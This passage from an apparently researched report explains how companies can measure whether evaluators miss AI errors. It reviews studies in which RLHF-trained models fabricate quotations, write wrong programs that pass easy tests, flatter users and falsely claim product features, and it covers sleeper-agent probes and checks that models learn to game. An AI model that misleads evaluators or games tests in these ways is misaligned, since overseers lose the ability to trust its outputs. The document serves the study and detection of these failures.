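Wen and colleagues avoided this by calculating the false acceptance rate only on questions that both models got wrong. This matched rate shows whether one model writes more convincing wrong answers, but it leaves out the change in which questions the model fails. A company that wants to know whether its engineers can still see a new model's failures should also report the unmatched rate, calculated on all the questions each model got wrong. If only the unmatched rate rises, the engineers need help with harder work. If both rise, something about the answers themselves has become more misleading.

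### How many outputs the test needs

Only wrong outputs count towards the false acceptance rate, so the size of the test depends on how many of them it contains. Suppose the rate is 30% for the current model and the company wants to notice if it is 48% for the next one. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting one this large. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, the number of wrong outputs needed from each model is

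$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With rates of 30% and 48%, this gives about 114. Detecting half that difference, 30% against 39%, takes nearly four times as many, about 436.

If evaluators judge everything a model produces, the time needed depends on how often the model is wrong. The figures below for each model assume ten minutes per output.

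| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to judge | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 176 | 29 |
| 20% | 570 | 95 |
| 5% | 2,280 | 380 |

The measurement takes more questions as the model improves, and more still if two models are compared only on questions both get wrong. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one question in 400, so finding 114 such questions requires testing about 45,600. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which would bring the number down towards 2,280.

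The company can save most of the reviewers' time by applying the gold labels first. It can run 2,280 outputs through an automatic test, pick out the 114 that fail and mix them with 114 that pass. Reviewing those takes 38 hours instead of 380. But the reviewers will then see an error in every second output instead of one in 20, which will probably make them more suspicious than they are in their normal work, so the measured rate of accepted errors may be too low. And where only an expert can supply the labels, an expert still has to judge all 2,280 outputs.

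The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent. They aren't when one engineer gives many of them, because some people are more trusting than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ measures how similar one person's verdicts are. If each engineer judges 20 and ρ is only 0.05, the test needs 222 wrong outputs from each model instead of 114.

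By this standard, the 39% in the Stack Overflow study is a rough figure. ChatGPT had answered only five of the study's eight questions wrongly, and a different five could have given quite a different result.

### Whether capability makes errors harder to see

Like the Stack Overflow study, three further studies used models that had not been trained to win approval from the people who judged them, so they help separate the effect of capability from that of training for approval. They show that people overlook many errors, but provide much less evidence about whether people overlook more as models improve.

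In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the certainty of their wording. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

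Steyvers and colleagues compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which they read from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The calibration gap is how much worse people's confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. Confidence is well calibrated when answers rated 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. The discrimination gap is how much worse people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who knows that a model is right 60% of the time and rates every answer at 60% is well calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers made the model's explanations sound hesitant when its confidence was low and firm when it was high.

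So some errors are hard to see because of how the model words them, and better wording makes them easier to see even when the model's ability stays the same. The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right and PaLM2 50%. People used to a more reliable chatbot would tend to overrate the models on such questions. The study can't show whether the overestimate changes with capability, because GPT-4o answered a different kind of question from the other two models.

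In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models of different strength, dating from 2020 to 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. Some had only learned to predict text, while others had further training to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback. The tests covered sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. The difficulty of each question was based on how hard ordinary people expected it to be.

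The researchers sorted the models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. Larger models and models with the further training were correct more often. But the models with further training also gave many more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. Among responses that weren't correct, the share that were incorrect rather than avoidant grew with model size.

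This kind of change leaves more failures unnoticed even if evaluators are as skilled as before. Suppose an early model gives 40 correct answers, 40 avoidant ones and 20 wrong ones, and a later model gives 60, 5 and 35. Avoidant responses are obvious failures. If evaluators accept 40% of wrong answers from either model, they notice 52 of the early model's 60 failures and 26 of the later model's 40. Unnoticed failures rise from 8 to 14, while the false acceptance rate stays at 40%. The company should therefore count refusals and non-answers as well as wrong answers when it replaces a model.

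Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether responses were correct, avoidant or incorrect, or say they were unsure. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard. The researchers considered this error rare enough to be safe only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. They conclude that relying on human oversight of these systems is hazardous where truth is critical. They list as a limitation that most participants were not experts. The models also didn't use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

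The study supports part of the claim that capability makes errors harder to see. But it reports people's mistakes by question difficulty, not model strength, so it doesn't show that evaluators accept a larger share of a stronger model's errors. One finding also weakens the expectation that a stronger model's remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, which people judge badly. In the model families studied, the newer models improved mainly on harder questions and still failed some easy ones.

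In a more recent study, *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess anonymised models over three rounds, with new tasks and assessment forms each time. As the tasks grew denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also confused criteria that were supposed to be separate, such as correctness and relevance. Because the tasks and forms changed together, it is unclear how much of the decline in their judgement came from harder material, and fatigue may have contributed. Using the same models and the same kind of task throughout would have been a better test.

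To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to give the same questions to several sizes of model from one family, hold the length and style of the answers constant, and give evaluators the same time and tools for each model. None of these studies did that, so their results are consistent both with errors getting harder to see as models improve and with people having always missed about this many.

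### When the gold label is wrong

All these rates are accurate only if the gold labels are right. If a test is too lax, it passes faulty work, and an engineer who accepts that work appears to have judged well. The false acceptance rate is then too low, and it misses the errors subtle enough to get past the test. A test that is too strict makes the rate too high, because it fails correct work and an engineer who rightly accepts that work appears to have been fooled.

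Labels that wrongly fail correct outputs distort the measured false acceptance rate more as models improve. Suppose that engineers accept 30% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, whichever model they review, and that faulty tests fail 20 correct outputs from each of two models. The older model has 480 real errors, so the 20 mislabelled outputs make up 4% of its supposed failures and the measured rate is 32%. The newer model has only 47 real errors, so the mislabelled outputs make up 30% of its supposed failures and the measured rate is 48%. The company would conclude that its engineers were getting worse at spotting errors, when their ability hadn't changed.

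Two well-known benchmarks contained faulty labels on about this scale. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, each with tests that decide whether a model has fixed it. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older set, after three engineers had independently reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed anything they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82.

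Most of these tests were too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three. The best published score on the whole set was 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failures. If a model with that score failed all 82 faulty problems, only about 14 of its failures could be real errors.

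OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, evidently from training data. Some models may therefore have passed flawed tests because they remembered the names those tests required, while correct solutions that used other names would have failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are also broken. A review in which AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final call found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 34.1% broken. The two reviews disagreed most over lax tests, which let incomplete fixes pass and so would hide the mistakes of evaluators who accept those fixes. The engineers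 chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Answer keys in mathematics weren't much better than those in software, even though mathematics has clearer standards of correctness. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, each with an answer that a computer can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

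Stronger labels take more work and still have weaknesses. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who gathered at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI, a job that often takes a journal half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. A program can remove this doubt by checking every step of a proof, but only against a written formal version of the problem. For a set of 68 open problems, Epoch AI had AI write 18 of the formal versions and warned that they might contain mistakes. If a mistake changed the problem slightly, a flawless proof of the changed version would still be labeled correct.

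The company can reduce the effect of wrong labels by rechecking labels before it reports a rate. An expert with plenty of time should look at every output where the engineers and the label disagree, without knowing which side gave which verdict. The expert should also examine a random sample of the outputs that both accepted, to find errors that both missed. This procedure can't produce a rate for work with no reliable label, such as judging what a research result implies. A low false acceptance rate on the company's scripts is weak evidence that its engineers rarely approve bad conclusions.

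## Testing whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

If the company's engineers accept many of the agent's wrong answers, the work may be hard to judge, or training on approval may have taught the agent to produce wrong answers that look right. The company can distinguish these explanations by comparing matched false acceptance rates from before and after the training.

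Wen and colleagues tested this in a paper published at ICLR 2025 and found that human evaluators accepted wrong answers much more often after the model was trained on human approval. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that the model had usually received too little text to work out the right answer, so it is unclear how much of the increase ordinary RLHF would produce.

### Three rewards

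Wen and colleagues describe RLHF in terms of three rewards, each of which gives a number to an output.

- The true reward, R*, is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't, according to a check that is too expensive to use throughout training.
- The human reward, R^human, is the verdict of an evaluator with limited time.
- The training reward, R^train, is an automatic imitation of the human reward, usually a reward model. The model trains on this one.

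Wen and colleagues expected the training reward to reflect the evaluators' weaknesses, as the reward model did with the robot hand. If evaluators tend to believe confident arguments, for instance, training will produce more confident arguments, and approval will rise even if correctness doesn't. They call this U-Sophistry (the U is for "unintended"). Researchers in several earlier studies had made misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to mislead people.

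Most known cases of reward hacking are easy to see. In one, a model trained to write summaries that shared many words with a reference summary produced barely readable text, which any reader could reject. Training is less likely to produce outputs that mislead evaluators, because the model never receives those evaluators' verdicts, and an output that exploits the training reward would also have to fool people.

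### The experiment

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it on 531 examples to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One answer was correct, and the other was the wrong answer that earlier readers had voted for most often.

They then trained this model in two settings. In the task-specific setting, the reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. In the general setting, it learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask two models a question and pick the better answer.

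The third setting was programming, with DeepSeek-Coder-7B. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues simulated the verdicts. In a pilot study, evaluators usually judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. It predicted the verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did, which had a correlation of only 0.49 with them.

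Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading questions and 20 students for the programs, and gave each ten practice items. They dropped people who agreed blindly with the model, were careless, or submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. This left 35 evaluators for reading and 10 for programming. Ordinary reviewers, without this screening, might accept more wrong answers.

Evaluators of the reading questions could consult the passage during their three minutes, and evaluators of the programs could write tests and run the code during their ten. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset. On 200 of these, split about evenly, the model was either right both before and after training or wrong both times. Each false acceptance rate is therefore based on roughly 100 wrong answers from each version of the model, slightly fewer than the 114 the company would need to detect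 a rise from 30% to 48%. Wen and colleagues found almost exactly that rise for programs.

### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
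| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the task-specific setting, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

The first two rows also show something about correct answers. Let c be the share of answers that are correct and r the fraction of correct answers that evaluators reject. The accepted wrong answers count towards both the error rate and the approval rate, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

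$$\text{error rate} - \text{approval rate} = c(2r - 1)$$

In the task-specific setting, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, r must have risen by nearly ten points. Evaluators therefore accepted more of the wrong answers and rejected more of the correct ones. The extra rejections may reflect more "unsure" verdicts, which counted as rejections. The same calculation gives little change in r for the other two settings, so almost all of the added errors there were wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

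Wen and colleagues also checked whether the averages could be explained by a few gullible evaluators, or by evaluators putting in less effort on the trained model's answers. The error rate rose for most evaluators in every setting. Statistical tests gave a 0.3% chance of differences this large in each reading setting if training had no effect, and a 4.9% chance in programming, where there were only ten evaluators. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model. On the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

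As a control, they also used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train models on the true reward, correctness, instead of a reward that imitated human verdicts. Evaluators judged the control's outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the imitation reward. In the reading task, the control's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of reward caused the rise in false acceptance.

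### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's evidence more convincing. One question was about what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do, and the model answered it wrongly both before and after training. Before training, it gave a loose argument about publishers saving money. After training, it supported its answer with what looked like quotations from the text, including named researchers and estimates of savings in billions of dollars. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

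The trained model also chose real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, which made checking against the text less useful. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model more often defended one option throughout, with the mistake hidden in a small error about cause and effect. On reading questions, evaluators were more often completely confident in their wrong verdicts when judging the trained model.

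In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. This happened even when the trained model's program was worse. For one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed one of the evaluator's tests. The training reward had depended on the two easiest tests for each problem, and people tend to write easy tests.

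The programs were also harder to read. They used fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that divide up a task, and more complicated branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests, which the programs passed. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The untrained model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there had been two, and evaluators recognised this common error at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't make this error, and it passed all five tests an evaluator wrote.

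An engineer who runs three simple tests on a program is checking roughly what the training reward checked, so a pass is little evidence about the rest of the program. The company's engineers should include some tests with large or unusual inputs and send back code they can't follow.

### A detector that failed

Developers might hope to find misleading answers by examining the numbers a model computes while producing them. A probe is a small program that tries to predict something from those numbers, such as whether an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had worked well on a sleeper agent, a model trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the original probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time.

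The original method compares the model's activity on two short texts, one where an assistant agrees that it is a helpful AI and one where it denies this. The difference gives a direction in the model's activity, and the probe measures how far the activity for a new output lies along that direction. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activity, and they tested many settings. The best result on their own trained model was little better than guessing.

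One possible reason is that the sleeper agent's internal activity differed whenever the trigger appeared, which gave the probe a consistent difference to detect. A model that gets a problem wrong may have no internal sign of the mistake. The result doesn't show that probes can't work on models trained with RLHF, but success on a model deliberately trained to mislead is weak evidence that a detector will work on one that became misleading by accident.

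### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track) that serious bugs in the training setup may account for much of the effect. When they reran the experiment's code for the general reading setting, reward rose and correctness fell slightly during training, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

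When Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that the code had cut the stories short before giving them to the model. The limit was 482 tokens (words or parts of words), while the stories averaged about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable, because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the limit was about an eighth of that. They had GPT-4o, a stronger model, rate whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer its question. It rated the story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

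Given these figures, the model would get only about 56% right if it answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest. Its accuracy before training was about 52%, so it had almost no room to improve unless it could use clues in the wording of the options. This makes it much less surprising that its correctness barely changed. The control did improve, which suggests there were some clues to learn from, assuming it also trained on shortened stories.

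The reward models had even less information. Both the task-specific and the general reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't check an argument against the text, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right, and the model lost no reward for inventing a quotation. A table in the original paper's appendix lists no passage among the inputs to the reading model and the task-specific reward model, but the main text doesn't explain that these models were trained without the full story.

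The problems in programming were milder. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit could have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for evaluators to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

### The corrected run

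Chandna and colleagues then repeated training in the general reading setting with three changes. They gave the model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process far longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the instructions to resemble those of an earlier study in which judges could see which quotations were genuine.

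Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. A training curve in the appendix ends at a similar accuracy but starts at 36%, perhaps partly because some early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. Either way, training against a reward model that imitated human preferences made the model much better at the task once both models could see the text.

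To find out which change mattered, they ran another version that restored the missing text but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story was essential for learning the task. But the fall in correctness they had seen with the original code didn't return. They didn't test whether the newer model or the new instructions prevented it. Each run with full stories needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a limited academic budget.

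The corrected run doesn't directly test whether wrong answers became more convincing, because no human evaluators judged them. Chandna and colleagues count training as reward hacking when the training reward rises while correctness falls, and they argue that a model has to exploit the reward model in this way before it can exploit people. But a model could become more accurate while its remaining errors became more persuasive.

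For example, suppose false acceptance rose in the corrected run as it did in the original general setting, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, the number of wrong ones would fall from 51 to 28, and evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers instead of 24. Users would be slightly better off. But evaluators would catch only about 8 wrong answers instead of 27, and they would be less able to notice if the model later did worse on harder questions. The corrected run's results are consistent with this rise in false acceptance and also with no rise.

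Chandna and colleagues also didn't train a corrected version with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems. They didn't train a corrected version of the programming model either.

They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products whose developers trained on their own users' ratings. One example is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Training on users' ratings can even produce a model that manipulates only some users. But they doubt that this experiment shows how much models trained the usual way, on hired raters' verdicts, mislead people.

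### The reply

Wen and colleagues respond in the LessWrong version of the critique (2025) that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. The experiment was a model organism, a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They didn't instruct the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that many ordinary training signals can be exploited, so using one shouldn't count as intending the result.

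They reply to doubts about realism that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. The largest developers may be able to afford to train on full texts, but many other companies can't. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to simulate human raters who don't have time to check a long document, as some earlier oversight experiments did.

Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier work had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' own study could also consult the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent. The original paper also described its results as arising from "standard, innocuous practices", which would lead readers to expect a model that could see the text it was answering questions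 about.

Whatever Wen and colleagues intended, the reading experiment is still informative about training in which the judge giving the reward can't check the answers and the model usually can't work them out. A company faces something similar when it trains an agent on work where raters see an argument but can't verify it. In the experiment, training under these conditions produced more persuasive wrong answers. When both model and judge could see the evidence, training produced more correct answers. Together, the results suggest that the effect of training on approval depends on how much of the work the judge can check, though the corrected run also used a different model and different instructions.

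### What survives in each setting

In the task-specific reading setting, evaluators accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, and the critique doesn't challenge their verdicts. The result shows that a model can learn to persuade people by training on a reward model that can't check facts. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the reward model can check facts, and nobody has published a corrected version of this setting alongside the critique.

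The evidence from the general reading setting has weakened more. Its human results still hold for the model that Wen and colleagues trained, but the corrected run contradicts the idea that training with a reward model based on ordinary user preferences leaves correctness unchanged. The setting therefore no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Finding out whether the corrected model's wrong answers are more convincing would take another human study.

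The programming result is the strongest of the three. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the explanation for the effect is specific and plausible, because training rewarded programs for passing easy tests and evaluators wrote easy tests. But the training did not use human verdicts directly, so the result depends on how well two easy tests stand in for a person. It also relies on ten evaluators and a difference that only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A corrected run could still reduce the effect, particularly if longer programs were more readable.

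These experiments all used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far weaker than the agents companies now use for programming. A stronger model could get more of its reward by being right, as the corrected run suggests, but its remaining mistakes could also be much harder to spot.

### Answers that agree with the evaluator

An answer can also be convincing because it matches what the reader already believes. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in ways its developers don't want, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when users said they liked it. When users questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong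 answer, even hesitantly, lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

All five assistants had training on human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at what people had rewarded. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

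$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much people favour the feature, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in data it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

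A later analysis further weakens this evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset, Chatbot Arena data and a third collection, and considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses agreed with users slightly more on average, but ties were common. The largest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, and rewarding a model for agreeing with a true claim doesn't teach it to flatter. The paper concludes that preference data can contain pressure to agree in some places, depending on the subject and how researchers collected the ratings.

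Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people and reward models prefer convincing falsehoods. They wrote or generated responses to 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, they used the sycophantic response that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was much more polished than a typical response. Claude 2's reward model preferred it to a plain correction 95% of the time, though this comparison is rather unfair because the plain correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually preferred the truth, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the falsehood 45% of the time.

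Crowd workers faced the same choice between an explained correction and a sycophantic response, with five people judging each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so flattery can't explain their choices. They sometimes misjudged which argument was better. This supports the part of Wen and colleagues' account in which people reward some wrong answers because they can't check them.

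Evidence that training then makes sycophancy worse was mixed. Choosing the best of several responses according to Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present at the start of that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. The researchers also had a model produce sycophantic responses to the hardest misconceptions and picked the best of 4,096. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the picks were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%.

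### Customers who are satisfied too early

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting in which the model always had the facts and the user didn't. A shopping assistant could see the price and eight features of three products, though some entries were missing. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to learn about the products by asking the assistant. The assistant could have answered truthfully, so this setup avoids a central weakness of the reading experiment.

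The difficulty lies in when the customer gives feedback. Someone who rates the assistant before using the product has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's answers influence that prediction. Writing s for a possible state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and U(s) for how good the purchase is in that state, a simplified version of their account is

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

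where b(s) is the customer's belief after the conversation and p(s) is a separate estimate of the facts that the conversation can't alter. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks there is a 30% chance of 8K expects −0.4. If the assistant falsely confirms the feature and the customer's belief rises to 95%, the expected value rises to 0.9, although the true value is −1. Training on immediate ratings rewards the false answer, and training on ratings after the outcome doesn't.

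Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in both ways, in this setting and in two others, recommending restaurants and courses. A larger model played the customer and supplied the ratings, with 11,000 comparisons for each kind of task. True utility was −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K when none did.

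They then tested Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half using a version trained on immediate ratings and half using one trained on simulated outcomes.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

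Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. Their ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback also didn't correlate significantly with true utility, so a company that collected only those ratings couldn't have told which conversations had gone well.

This is good evidence that people can't see the failures this kind of training produces. However, the feedback came from a simulated customer, so the result depends on how closely that customer's ratings resemble a person's. The human study also compared two trained assistants without including the original model, so it doesn't measure how much training on immediate ratings damaged the model, though the simulated results do show a decline during training. On wider tests, training on immediate ratings changed the original Llama-3-8B only slightly. For example, its average score on a test of avoiding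 false statements went from 0.44 to 0.43, while the assistant trained on simulated outcomes scored 0.50.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines a broader kind of untruthfulness. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The paper introduces a Bullshit Index, which measures how indifferent a model's statements are to the truth, and divides bullshit into four categories: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. Its tests include the shopping task, a set of political questions and 2,400 new scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant. RLHF significantly increased bullshit, and having models reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular.

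Paltering matters especially to an evaluator, because checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the fault. But the index measures what models produce, so a high score doesn't show that people believe it. Wen and colleagues' false acceptance rates and Liang and colleagues' ratings measure belief more directly.

### Repeating the test

A company that buys its agent can't repeat the training, but it can ask the developer for a version of the agent from before it was trained on human approval, or for results from a test that meets the following conditions.

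1. The model receives all the material it needs. Before training, someone should read a sample of its inputs exactly as the software delivers them and try to answer the questions. This would have revealed the missing stories in minutes.
2. The reward model receives the same material. If researchers want to study judges who can't see the evidence, they should train one version with the evidence and one without, and say so. The difference between the two would show how much the judge's ignorance contributes.
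3. The starting model gives sensible answers. A model that answers B to nearly nine questions in ten isn't reading the question, and a simple count of its answers would show this.
4. A control trains on the true reward, with everything else the same. If false acceptance rises just as much in the control, training on human approval isn't the cause.
5. Human evaluators supply the verdicts, under the same blind conditions as in any test of false acceptance. A reward model's scores can't replace their verdicts, because the aim is to find out whether people accept the errors.
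6. Besides the matched wrong answers, the comparison includes questions that both versions answered correctly, to show whether evaluators have become more suspicious of good work.
7. Researchers repeat the training several times from different random starting points. Adding evaluators makes the estimate for one trained model more precise, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

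## Searching for failures in the outputs nobody checks

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward depended on two easy tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed easy tests. The same could happen with any check that a developer trains a model against, whether people, test programs or another AI system do the checking. A company that relies on a check should therefore search for failures in whatever the check doesn't cover.

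### How training moves failures

An agent can do a task correctly, fail in a way that the check catches, or fail in a way that the check misses. Correct outputs and missed failures get the same reward. As training makes caught failures rarer, it makes both of these more common, in proportion to how common each already was.

A simplified formula describes one round of training. Let p(x) be the probability of behaviour x, and let r(x) be 1 if the behaviour passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. Then

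$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

where β measures how strongly training favours reward. In this invented example, each round makes behaviour that passes three times as likely relative to behaviour that fails, and training lasts three rounds.

| | Correct | Failure that the check catches | Failure that the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent can often do, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
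| Tasks the agent can often do, after | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| Tasks the agent can't do, before | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Tasks the agent can't do, after | 0% | 25% | 75% |

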